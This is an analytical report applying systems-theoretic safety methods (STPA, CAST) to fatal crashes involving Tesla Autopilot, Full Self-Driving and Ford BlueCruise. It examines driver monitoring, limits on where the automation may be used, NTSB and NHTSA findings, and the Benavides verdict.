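The apparent disagreement between NHTSA and Banks and colleagues is partly about wording. Banks and colleagues write that NHTSA concluded that human error was the primary cause. NHTSA's closing report says the crash appeared to involve an extended distraction and stresses the driver's duty to pay attention, but it never names human error as the cause. It also states that manufacturers have a responsibility to design with the inattentive driver in mind.

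The only real disagreement between NHTSA and the NTSB was about whether Tesla had done enough to keep drivers engaged. NHTSA was broadly satisfied, while the NTSB found that monitoring drivers through the steering wheel was not effective. Timing explains part of the difference, because NHTSA took account of a September 2016 software update that tightened the warnings, whereas the NTSB's finding concerned the version in the crashed car. But the NTSB knew about the update and still asked manufacturers for better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged. The NTSB has the stronger case, because the car had detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in 37 minutes, yet its warnings never went beyond the first chime.

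The choice of system boundary also affects how an analysis treats the truck driver. The NTSB's probable cause lists him first, but Banks and colleagues treat the truck only as a hazard in the Tesla driver's surroundings, and NHTSA had no reason to examine him in an inquiry about Teslas. An analyst relying on either of the latter two documents would probably make no recommendation about trucks. The NTSB, by contrast, repeated its call for vehicles, including heavy trucks, to carry equipment that transmits their position and speed to others nearby. Such equipment could have given the Tesla the feedback about crossing traffic that its own sensors did not provide.

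An analysis's recommendations depend as much on where it stops asking why as on where it draws the system boundary. Ergin's Five Whys analysis concludes that the driver was not sufficiently informed or aware of the system's limits, so it recommends better information for drivers. The evidence does not establish that conclusion. The NTSB said only that he either did not know the manual's guidance or did not heed it, and Banks and colleagues cite public videos in which he tested what the system could do. If he knew the limits and had stopped worrying about them, more information would have changed little.

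### A systems-theoretic reading of another Autopilot failure

In 2020 Simon Friedmann and Julian Ott, of the automotive software company Elektrobit, published an introduction to STPA in Electronic Design that used Autopilot as its example. In their case, unlike at Williston, version 2.5 of the system stops detecting one lane marking, follows the other, and steers towards a barrier. The unsafe control action is inadequate steering, caused by a rule to follow whichever marking remains, combined with a process model in which the car is still in a valid lane.

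No part was broken in this example either, but it does not explain the Williston crash, where the car was correctly following its lane and the missing information concerned a truck. The article identifies no particular crash and cites no crash data, so it is not an accident investigation. Friedmann and Ott argue that STPA could have revealed the problem in advance, but they started from a known failure. They show that STPA can represent such a scenario, but not that a team of analysts would have thought of it.

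Their control structure for adaptive cruise control has five loops, which connect only the driver, the control unit, the car and its surroundings. It does not include the manufacturer or a regulator. This is enough for teaching the method and for finding a flaw in a steering rule. The same diagram could show that the driver and the software both failed to brake at Williston, but it would have no place for Tesla's decision to let Autopilot run on a road with crossing traffic.

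## Analysing driver monitoring as a feedback loop

The manufacturer of a Level 2 car relies on two control loops to catch mistakes by the automation and the driver. In one, the driver supervises the automation by watching the road and steering or braking when the car handles it badly. In the other, the automation supervises the driver through monitoring and alerts, and some cars also slow down if the driver ignores the alerts.

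This account of two loops is reconstructed from investigators' findings. The weak point of the monitoring loop, by Ashby's test for a controller, is its feedback, because no sensor measures attention directly. Carmakers therefore have to decide how much steering force, or how long a gaze at the road, counts as attention.

### What steering force reveals

Monitoring drivers with a torque sensor leads to both unnecessary alerts and missed ones. A driver who is watching the road closely may get an alert because their hand is resting too lightly on the wheel for the sensor to register, while a driver who grips the wheel while reading a message may get none.

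Smyth and colleagues point out that needless alerts also do harm, because people come to treat a familiar alarm as less urgent. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a study of everyday driving with Level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel. Drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at highway speed.

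Three Autopilot crashes suggest that steering force is a poor measure of attention. At Williston, the car detected the driver's hands for about 1% of the time that Autopilot was on. In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stopped fire truck in Culver City, California, and the NTSB found that the car had detected the driver's hands for 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds, or about 6% (Fortune, 2019). At Mountain View two months later, according to Smyth and colleagues, the driver's hands were off the wheel only about a third of the time. If steering force tracked attention, the Mountain View driver should have been by far the most alert of the three, but none of them responded to the obstacle ahead.

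### The Mountain View crash in both loops

The crash happened on the morning of 23 March 2018 at a left-hand exit from US Highway 101, where the main lanes and the exit ramp split around a gore area, a paved wedge that ends at a concrete barrier. According to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating* (2018), which cites the NTSB's preliminary report, the driver had used Autopilot four times in a 32-minute trip, the last time for 18 minutes and 55 seconds without a break. During that stretch the car gave him two visual alerts and one audible alert to put his hands on the wheel, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. KQED reported that the car detected his hands three times in the final minute, for 34 seconds in total, but not in the last six seconds.

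KPBS (2018) reported that the car was following another vehicle at 65 mph eight seconds before impact. A second later it began to steer left, into the gore area. Four seconds before impact it no longer detected a vehicle ahead, and then accelerated from 62 mph to nearly 71, towards the 75 mph the driver had set. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

The driver had enough feedback to intervene if he was watching the road, because he could have seen the barrier and felt the car move left. He probably also knew about this fault. ABC7 News reported from NTSB documents that Autopilot had steered towards the same spot on earlier trips, and that he had taken over to stay in his lane. The NTSB judged that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. Ignorance of the system's limits is therefore a poor explanation, and a clearer manual would probably not have saved him. Taking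 over successfully on earlier trips may have persuaded him that he could always correct the car in time, but there is no evidence of what he concluded from them.

Before the Mountain View crash, the monitoring software had registered hands on the wheel for more than half of the last minute. Six seconds without them is a short lapse for such a system. When Ford's system requires hands on the wheel, it waits 15 seconds before its first alert. The whole emergency at Mountain View lasted seven seconds, so a torque sensor could have worked perfectly and still produced no useful warning.

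The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* lists the ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor because it "facilitated the driver's complacency and inattentiveness". That criticism applies better to the 15 minutes without alerts than to the last six seconds, because during those minutes the car gave the driver no sign that he was supervising it badly.

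Smyth and colleagues dispute the NTSB's use of the word "distraction", which they say implies that the driver's main task was driving and that something briefly drew him away from it. They think he had stopped treating driving as his task, and they prefer "inattention". The choice of word affects the remedy. Calling the problem distraction focuses attention on the phone, and the NTSB did address recommendations to Apple, Google and other makers of portable devices. If the problem is inattention, an analyst is led to ask why the driver felt free to stop supervising, which is also the question in a CAST analysis. The NTSB partly met this objection by naming overreliance on Autopilot alongside distraction.

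Smyth and colleagues also reject the NTSB's finding that the driver's familiarity with the car played no part, since long experience may have led him to trust it too much. Much of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "familiarity". The NTSB meant knowing how to operate the system, while Smyth and colleagues mean the expectations he had formed over months of use. By 2026 the NTSB was describing the same process. It still held that unfamiliarity had not been a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations, but it added that drivers learn through continued use to trust a system in certain situations and may then disengage.

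### What 956 crash reports can show

NHTSA examined a much larger set of crashes in investigation EA22002. Its closing report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the inquiry. They sorted the remaining 467 by what happened.

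- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver's own inputs had inadvertently switched off Autosteer.
- In 145, the car left the road in low traction, for example on a wet surface.

In a STAMP reconstruction, each group of crashes needs a different remedy, though NHTSA did not analyse them as control problems. The frontal crashes, like the Mountain View crash, are failures of supervision, and better monitoring might prevent some of them. In the Autosteer crashes, the driver's process model was probably wrong about who was steering. A driver can make that mistake while watching the road, so the remedy is a clearer signal when control of the steering passes between the car and the driver. The low-traction crashes raise the question of whether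 the automation should have been available in such conditions.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined "weak usage controls and high control authority". Autopilot did so much of the driving, and was so easy to engage, that it encouraged drivers to trust it more than its checks on them justified. In 2017 the agency had been broadly satisfied with Tesla's safeguards, but in 2024 it found that the controls were insufficient and had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes, a position much closer to the NTSB's. By then Tesla had recalled the cars to strengthen the warnings.

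The sorting is good evidence that the problem recurs and cannot be explained by one careless owner or one faulty batch of sensors. NHTSA saw the pattern in every Tesla model and hardware version, and foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

The summary does not show how often supervision fails. The 211 frontal crashes make up 45% of the 467 sorted and 22% of all those reviewed, but neither figure is the share of Autopilot crashes that inattention caused. Some of the crashes set aside for lack of data may belong among the 211, but the summary gives only one total for all four reasons for setting a crash aside, so it is unclear how many lacked data. The count also depends on what the press and companies reported, since 421 of the 467 crashes appear in press stories or in reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which obliges companies to report certain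 crashes. The summary does not compare crashes per mile with and without Autopilot, so it cannot show whether the system made driving more dangerous overall.

Investigators placed crashes in the frontal group because an attentive driver would have had time to act, so citing the group's size as proof that 211 drivers were inattentive partly repeats the definition. Failing to respond despite ample time does suggest inattention, but only evidence about a particular driver, such as gaze data or phone records, can show what he or she was doing.

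### What long-term users say

Interviews help to explain why drivers' supervision declines. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) draws on 103 interviews, averaging 78 minutes, with people who used Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of a more capable Tesla system that also made turns at junctions. It cites an earlier study of Tesla users, by Nordhoff and others, which found that long exposure to reliable automation often led people to watch the road as a passenger would, and that in extreme cases drivers slept at the wheel.

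Suryana and colleagues used "meaningful human control" as their test rather than STAMP. The idea began in debates about autonomous weapons and has two conditions. The system must respond to what the people concerned reasonably expect of it, and at least one person must both understand the system and accept moral responsibility for what it does. They found that the responsibility condition was less fully met because drivers followed the safety rules inconsistently and differed in their confidence. Tesla had told Beta users to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and not to become complacent, but in control terms this was an instruction that not every driver followed.

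The interviews fit Banks and colleagues' reading of the Williston crash, in which months of reliable service led the driver to stop checking. In a STAMP reconstruction of this account, each uneventful trip gives the driver feedback that the car can manage alone. The failures that would correct this impression are rare, and the first serious one may be fatal.

Interviews cannot measure the rate of misuse. The researchers recruited mainly through Tesla groups on social media and referrals, which probably attracted enthusiasts. Tesla had also picked its Beta users partly by their safety scores, so those drivers may have been more careful than most. But people have little reason to invent embarrassing lapses, so the admissions are credible evidence that such lapses occur.

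### When a camera does the monitoring

A camera aimed at the driver's face directly shows where the driver is looking, but monitoring still depends heavily on the rules that interpret this information, as two fatal crashes in 2024 illustrate. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways. In each crash, the car hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

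BlueCruise counts a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. It then shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more urgent, and finally the car brakes to walking pace or a stop. However, the five-second countdown restarts whenever the camera records a forward gaze, even one of 0.2 seconds.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, the Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. The car recorded where he looked in the last five seconds before it struck a stopped Honda and killed its driver:

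- the centre screen for 1.4 seconds, then the road for 0.4;
- the screen for 1.6 seconds, then the road for 0.4;
- the screen for 1 second, then the road for 0.2.

He therefore looked at the road for one second in five, while the car travelled about 33 metres every second. The monitoring software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It alerted him twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

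Both alerts came early in the warning sequence. A driver who glances up after each one and then looks away again never triggers the stronger warnings or the automatic braking. Similarly, at Williston, the torque system's warnings never went beyond the first chime. Although the sensors differed, both systems let a brief response cancel the warning without checking whether the driver had resumed supervision. This comparison is a reconstruction, and the NTSB does not make it.

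Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, has stricter requirements for its top ratings. The car must give an alert after three seconds of looking away, and must also detect repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The San Antonio driver went well past the limit, according to the NTSB's figures. A system built to the European rule might still not have prevented the crash, because he had already had two alerts and looked away again after both. A rule that required stronger measures after earlier alerts would have been more likely to prevent it.

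For the last five seconds before the crash in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, the camera recorded the driver as looking forward, yet she did not react to two stopped cars, and two people died. A still image showed a rectangular object in her hand, and the NTSB concluded that she had probably been using her phone. When investigators tested a similar car, the software could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the line of sight.

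The driver's phone only partly explains the crash. She was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and was travelling at about 72 mph in a work zone with a limit of 45. Ford's monitoring detects distraction but was not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. If it had tracked her gaze correctly, it might have alerted her, but nobody can say how well she would have responded.

Even perfect gaze tracking would miss some failures of supervision. The NTSB mentions mind-wandering, and cites research on drivers who see a hazard but expect the automation to deal with it. These drivers are watching the road, but their process model is wrong. Ford's design gave drivers grounds for such an error. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that it has only ever detected as stationary. The owner's manual said that the system was not designed to avoid crashes,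 but did not mention this restriction. At the speeds of both crashes, safety therefore depended more on the driver than the manual made clear.

Two crashes are not enough to estimate how often BlueCruise's monitoring fails. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) reports Ford's figure for the system's use up to late 2026. Both crashed cars ran version 1.0, and the latest version is 1.4.

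### How STPA studies place the driver

Published STPA studies cover driver assistance in general or other features, not these crashes. They differ mainly in how detailed their model of the driver is and where they place the driver in the control structure.

In her MIT thesis, *Application of hierarchy to STPA*, Cabosky (2020) analysed a Level 2 highway feature proposed by Zenuity at three levels of detail. She concentrated on the interface between driver and feature, and aimed to show that the analysis at each level could yield useful findings about the design. The same approach is useful for crashes, though its application here to Mountain View and San Antonio is a reconstruction. In a coarse model, the two crashes look identical, because in both a driver stopped supervising and the car allowed it. A finer model separates the monitoring from the steering and shows that one car measured force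 and the other gaze. Only a model that includes the reset rule would show that 0.2 seconds of looking at the road counted as attention.

France's *Engineering for humans*, another MIT thesis, extended STPA to explain why people act as they do. Ordinary STPA requires analysts to look for the conditions behind a human error but gives them little guidance on human behaviour. France's method helps them ask why an unsafe action might have seemed appropriate at the time. She tried it on four versions of an automated parking system, with different levels of automation, and showed that analysts could use it to compare how each design would affect the operator's behaviour.

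Asking France's question about the San Antonio crash gives a scenario that "the driver was distracted" would leave out. The driver needed to find a charging station, and the directions were on the car's centre screen. BlueCruise was holding the lane and the speed. Each glance at the road cleared the alert, which could easily suggest to him that a glance was enough. This scenario is also a reconstruction, and what it says about his beliefs is tentative. He told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and he declined to speak to the NTSB.

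In *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, Monkhouse and Ward (2024) criticise methods like France's for placing the human at the top of the control structure. They argue that this position suits an operator who supervises an industrial plant, but that a driver also takes part in the moment-to-moment control of the car. With some lane-keeping systems, for example, the driver and the software both apply force to the steering wheel. In a steer-by-wire car, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, a computer can blend the two inputs.

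Monkhouse's earlier thesis offers an alternative that divides driving into strategic tasks, manoeuvres and low-level control, and assigns responsibility for each competency to the driver or the automation. She describes three vehicle features as use cases, namely Autopilot, adaptive cruise control and a highway assist system. She derives unsafe control actions for the highway assist system and also applies the method to a more automated lane-keeping system. She presents the result as a proof of concept that engineers have yet to test in product development.

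The crash evidence supports the objection. In the 111 crashes where drivers inadvertently switched off Autosteer, the same input may have both steered the car and ended the automation. A diagram with the driver on top would show "switch off Autosteer" as a deliberate command, and an analyst could easily miss the accidental version. The top position also fits badly with monitoring. When BlueCruise slows the car because the driver will not look up, the software is overriding the driver, whom the diagram places above it.

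The hierarchy is still useful for showing how manufacturers and regulators constrain the car. For the vehicle itself, however, it is safer to draw the driver and the automation side by side, with separate lines for steering, switching the system on or off, and monitoring. The table lists unsafe control actions that such a diagram makes visible. They were all reconstructed from the investigations, not taken from the theses.

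| Controller | Unsafe control action | Scenario that explains it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque-based monitoring | Gives no alert while the driver is not watching and the car is steering out of its lane | Recent force on the wheel counts as attention, and the permitted lapse is longer than the emergency | Mountain View |
| Driver | Does not steer back as the car leaves its lane | A phone has his attention, and the car has needed little help for nearly 19 minutes | Mountain View |
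| Driver | Leaves the steering to the car when Autosteer is off | An unintended input has switched it off, and the driver has not noticed | 111 crashes in EA22002 |
| Camera-based monitoring | Restarts its countdown when the driver has not looked long enough to see a stopped car | The software counts a 0.2-second glance as renewed attention | San Antonio |
| Camera-based monitoring | Gives no alert while the driver is looking at a phone | The phone is in line with the road, so the software records a forward gaze | Philadelphia (probable) |
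| Adaptive cruise control | Does not slow for a stopped vehicle at more than 65 mph | Ford accepted this limit to avoid braking for harmless objects | San Antonio and Philadelphia |

### What the NTSB has asked for

Driver monitoring is a safety issue in five of the six crashes on the NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* list, and the agency has made recommendations about it since the Williston crash. After the Mountain View crash, it again asked six carmakers to monitor drivers with something better than steering torque. By March 2026, it had rated five of the carmakers' responses acceptable and one unacceptable.

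The NTSB had less success getting a common standard. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International, the engineering body that defined the levels of automation, to develop performance standards for driver monitoring, and asked NHTSA to make them compulsory. NHTSA later told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest, but that NHTSA could develop standards alone. The United States still had none when the NTSB reported on the Ford crashes. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024, and extended the rule to all new cars in July 2026.

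The NTSB replaced its 2020 requests with a more specific one. It asked NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at objects in front of it, and times its alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away. It asked Ford to make the same changes, but only in new vehicles.

These changes would improve the monitoring loop, but the NTSB also argued that monitoring is only one approach, and asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on designs that keep drivers engaged in the first place. It cited a survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, in which the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Design choices therefore seem to influence what drivers believe, although brands may also attract different kinds of driver.

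Shared steering is one such design. The software yields more readily to the driver's steering and keeps the car less exactly in the centre of the lane. According to research cited by the NTSB, drivers can feel this imperfection, so they rely on the automation less. The benefit applies only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so a hands-free mode lacks it.

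## Analysing limits on where the automation may be used

An operational design domain protects people only if some controller keeps the automation inside it. For a Level 2 car, the safety constraint is that the automation must not steer and control speed outside its domain, and the analyst has to find out who or what enforces this. The software might refuse to switch on, or the driver might have read the manual and follow it. Sometimes nobody enforces the limit, because the manufacturer relies on a driver who does not know it exists.

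Either enforcer needs feedback about the conditions, and the type depends on the limit. The crash evidence in the table's last column comes from investigators, and the rest of the table is a reconstruction.

| Limit | What the software would need | What the driver would need | Crashes outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crossing traffic | The car's position on a map that records junctions and driveways | A view of the junctions, and the knowledge that the software may miss crossing vehicles | Delray Beach, 2019 |
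| Enough grip | Readings of wheel slip, rain or temperature | The look and feel of the road, and the manufacturer's advice | Some or all of 145 road departures on Autopilot |
| Enough visibility | A measure of how well the cameras can see | A warning that leaves time to act | Nine crashes on Full Self-Driving |

The grip figure comes from NHTSA's investigation EA22002. The agency noted that drivers had used Autopilot in low-traction conditions, against Tesla's recommendations. The software did not enforce those recommendations.

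A map is the easiest of these sources for a manufacturer to provide, but it covers only part of a domain. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, by Yang, Di and colleagues, uses an NHTSA scheme that divides a domain into physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed limits, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. A stored map can hold the infrastructure and the permanent zones, but the system needs live feedback to detect fog, ice and new roadworks. The Philadelphia crash, for instance, happened in a work zone on a highway that Ford had mapped.

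### Delray Beach: the same crash on a similar road

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was heading south on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a truck coming out of a farm's private driveway slowed at the stop sign without stopping fully, then began to cross the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. Neither the car's driver nor Autopilot braked or steered away before the car hit the trailer at 69 mph. The car passed underneath, lost its roof and coasted another 1,680 feet (512 metres), and its driver died.

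Nearly three years after Williston, Autopilot again failed to respond to a truck crossing its path. The road made such an encounter likely. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reports about 34 junctions and private driveways along a five-mile stretch. A car travelling at 69 mph would pass one roughly every eight seconds.

The main difference from Williston is how long Autopilot had been on. According to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan's Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*, which draws on the NTSB's preliminary report, the Delray Beach driver switched Autopilot on about 10 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for slightly less than the last eight seconds. The Williston driver had used Autopilot for most of the 41 minutes before his crash. A long, uneventful spell of automated driving just before the crash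 therefore cannot explain the inattention at Delray Beach, though the NTSB still attributed it to overreliance. Habits from earlier trips could account for the inattention, or the driver may have switched Autopilot on because he wanted to attend to something else, but the timing alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The timing also affects the choice of remedy. As at Mountain View, the driver's lapse was probably too short for torque-based monitoring to catch. A block on engaging Autopilot would have taken effect about 300 metres before the driveway, and would not have depended on the driver's attention or on the software detecting the truck. It might not have saved him, since the truck would still have pulled out and people also hit trucks while steering for themselves. But he would have had to keep steering, which usually means looking at the road.

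The NTSB's probable cause begins, as it did for Williston, with the failures of the two drivers. The contributing factors also include Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had such limits. In a STAMP reconstruction, these are control actions that the manufacturer and the regulator, both above the driver in the control structure, did not provide.

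### Recommendation H-17-38

NHTSA had failed to develop a method that the NTSB requested in September 2017, in recommendation H-17-38, after its Williston investigation. The method was meant to verify that manufacturers of Level 2 vehicles build in safeguards that limit the automation to the conditions it was designed for.

NHTSA (2018) replied the following February that it had "no current plans" to develop one. The agency pointed to its voluntary guidance, which was written for Levels 3 to 5 but which it thought partly applied to Level 2. It said it would use its enforcement powers if it found a defect trend or incidents in which a system had not performed as designed. It also stressed driver education and asked the NTSB to close the recommendation as acceptably answered.

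One of those two triggers could not have detected the problem, because software that steers accurately along a road it was never meant for is performing as designed. The other, a defect trend, takes a number of crashes to establish, so NHTSA had chosen feedback that arrives mostly after people have been hurt. The agency had some reason for this choice, since it does not approve vehicles before sale and a verification method would have moved it towards approving a fast-changing technology in advance.

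The Delray Beach crash came 13 months after that reply. It is harder to show that NHTSA's inaction contributed to the crash than that Tesla's did, because a verification method adopted in 2018 would have helped this driver only if it had led Tesla to change the software within a year. No federal standard required the safeguards that NHTSA would have verified. The NTSB's finding is stronger evidence that a control was missing than that the control would have prevented the crash.

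In recommendation H-20-2, which NHTSA (2020) quotes in its response, the NTSB asked the agency to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, foreseeable misuse and the ability to use it outside its domain posed an unreasonable risk. The NTSB's *Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) called again for better oversight of systems that can operate outside their domain. EA22002 later examined some of these issues and ended with a recall, but the remedy, as NHTSA summarised it, concerned driver warnings and confusion about whether the automation was on. Investigating one company's cars after hundreds of crashes also cannot replace a general method of checking every manufacturer's cars.

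H-17-38 appears to be still open. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives closing dates for several other recommendations but not for this one. The list may not reflect a recent change, because its latest closing date is in September 2024 and it omits the NTSB's 2026 replacement of its driver-monitoring requests.

### Tesla's answer that the driver decides

The NTSB also asked six carmakers to build the safeguards themselves. In October 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Tesla that the other five had replied with the steps they were taking, and that Tesla was "the only manufacturer that did not officially respond" (IndustryWeek, *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades*). The NTSB can only make recommendations, so she could not require Tesla to act.

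Tesla left such limits out of Autopilot, telling the NTSB that they would not be appropriate because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

Leaving drivers to decide where to use the system has some merit. A driver can see roadworks that are missing from the map and can tell whether a seemingly quiet divided road really is quiet. Software that refused to engage because of an outdated map would annoy owners, and software that suddenly handed back control in the middle of a bend could cause a crash. NHTSA seems to have accepted that drivers are responsible for this decision. In a letter to Tesla about a later investigation, the agency suggested that drivers might not realise the decision was up to them, but it did not dispute that they were responsible for it.

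Ashby's test for a controller shows where the answer is weak. The driver can act by switching Autopilot off. On US 441 he also had good feedback, because the driveways were in plain view. But he also needed a good enough model of the software to understand why driveways mattered, and a reason to act on it when the car seemed to be driving without trouble. The display and the car's steady progress along the lane gave him neither.

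Tesla's software was also a controller, and like the driver, it had the relevant feedback. After Williston, Tesla changed Autopilot's hands-off alerts, and the timing of the new alerts depended partly on whether the car was on a preferred type of road, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*. So the software could distinguish between roads, at least roughly, before the Delray Beach crash. Tesla used this information to decide how soon to warn the driver, and could also have used it to decide whether Autopilot should engage.

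The answer also makes the driver responsible for both keeping the automation within its domain and catching its mistakes if it leaves, so a single lapse of attention can remove both protections.

### Strategic, tactical and operational control

A 2023 conference paper by Yang and colleagues, from the Chinese carmaker FAW and the consultancy Omnex, offers a way to diagram this problem. They built an STPA control structure for a Level 3 highway pilot, which monitors the road itself but requires a person to be ready to take over. They divided the automation into three controllers, following the levels of driving in SAE J3016.

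- The strategic controller sets the goal of the trip. It can also decline to start, or abandon the trip and seek a minimal risk condition.
- The tactical controller plans manoeuvres, using a model of the road and the other traffic.
- The operational controller steers, accelerates and brakes so that the car follows the planned path. It does not judge whether the path is safe.

The strategic controller is mainly responsible for limits on use. Yang and colleagues require it never to accept a goal unless it can guarantee reaching that goal safely. The passenger may propose a destination, but the automation decides whether to accept it. The automation must also keep reconsidering the goal as feedback comes in, and if conditions deteriorate, it either suggests that the user take over or changes the goal to a safe stop.

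The paper does not discuss the Delray Beach crash, but its structure can be used to separate three levels of control there. Operational control worked, since nothing suggests that the car strayed from its lane. Tactical control failed, because the software did not respond to the truck. The strategic decision to use the automation on that road was the driver's, and the software could not block it. At the strategic level, the unsafe control action is allowing automated driving where the tactical controller cannot handle crossing traffic.

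This also shows why limiting where automation may be used can be a reasonable engineering response to a weakness that nobody has yet fixed. The paper was written to support ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. A truck crossing ahead of Autopilot was a known hazardous scenario by 2019. Tesla could have made the software detect such trucks or prevented its use on roads where they cross.

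Yang and colleagues report 13 system-level hazards for a highway pilot in a large manufacturer's car, and list ten unsafe control actions as examples. All ten concern steering or speed once the feature is in use, and none concerns engaging it in the wrong place. They set strategic hazards aside as lying outside the driving task, and concentrate on the tactical controller, which they consider the most critical. That may be true of a Level 3 system that can refuse to start, but in Level 2 crashes such as Delray Beach, the strategic decision about where to use the feature most needs analysis.

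### Key Largo and the Benavides verdict

Another Florida crash on Autopilot, eight weeks after the one in Delray Beach, led a court to consider Tesla's responsibility. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Model S through a junction in Key Largo at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

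In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

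The 33% is a share of legal responsibility, which the jury had to assign so that the court could divide the damages. CAST does not assign percentages, so an analyst should not copy the figure into a causal account. The verdict also does not show that a limit on road type would have prevented the crash. Tesla maintained that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and a driver who does that without looking can crash any car. But he might not have bent down if the car had not been steering.

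Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there. Several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026.

- The Chamber's coalition objects to a legal duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features".
- The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish, and notes that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.
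- Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the judgment thrown out, or else the punitive award cut to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

The Chamber's objection matters most for limits on where the automation may be used. Like NHTSA's approach in 2017, it compares a manufacturer with its competitors. In a control structure, a damages award is a control action on the manufacturer, and in this case the award came more than six years after the crash.

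### When the cameras cannot see

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is also a Level 2 system, but Tesla sells it for city streets as well as highways, so its domain includes junctions. Poor visibility still limits it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) records that the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, by which time it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* adds that the agency was checking whether six more were connected. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from about 2.4 million. After this stage NHTSA either closes the case or seeks a recall; the upgrade is not itself a finding of a defect.

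FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras' view and to warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect the conditions or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In some of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

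Tesla's answer about Autopilot works less well here. A driver can see a driveway as well as any software can. He can also see fog, but he can't see how it affects the cameras, which may fail before he would begin to worry, so he depends on the car to warn him. The warning is useful only if the time the software takes to recognise the problem and alert him, plus the time he needs to respond, is shorter than the time left before the collision. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asked Tesla for most of these intervals and for a list of the conditions that the system cannot recognise.

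In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requests any studies of the effect on drivers. It separately asks what Tesla has done to reduce false detections and how much this has increased missed ones. Tesla does have to balance the two, since drivers would learn to ignore a detector that reacted whenever the sun was low, but this does not by itself justify a quieter warning when the detector is right.

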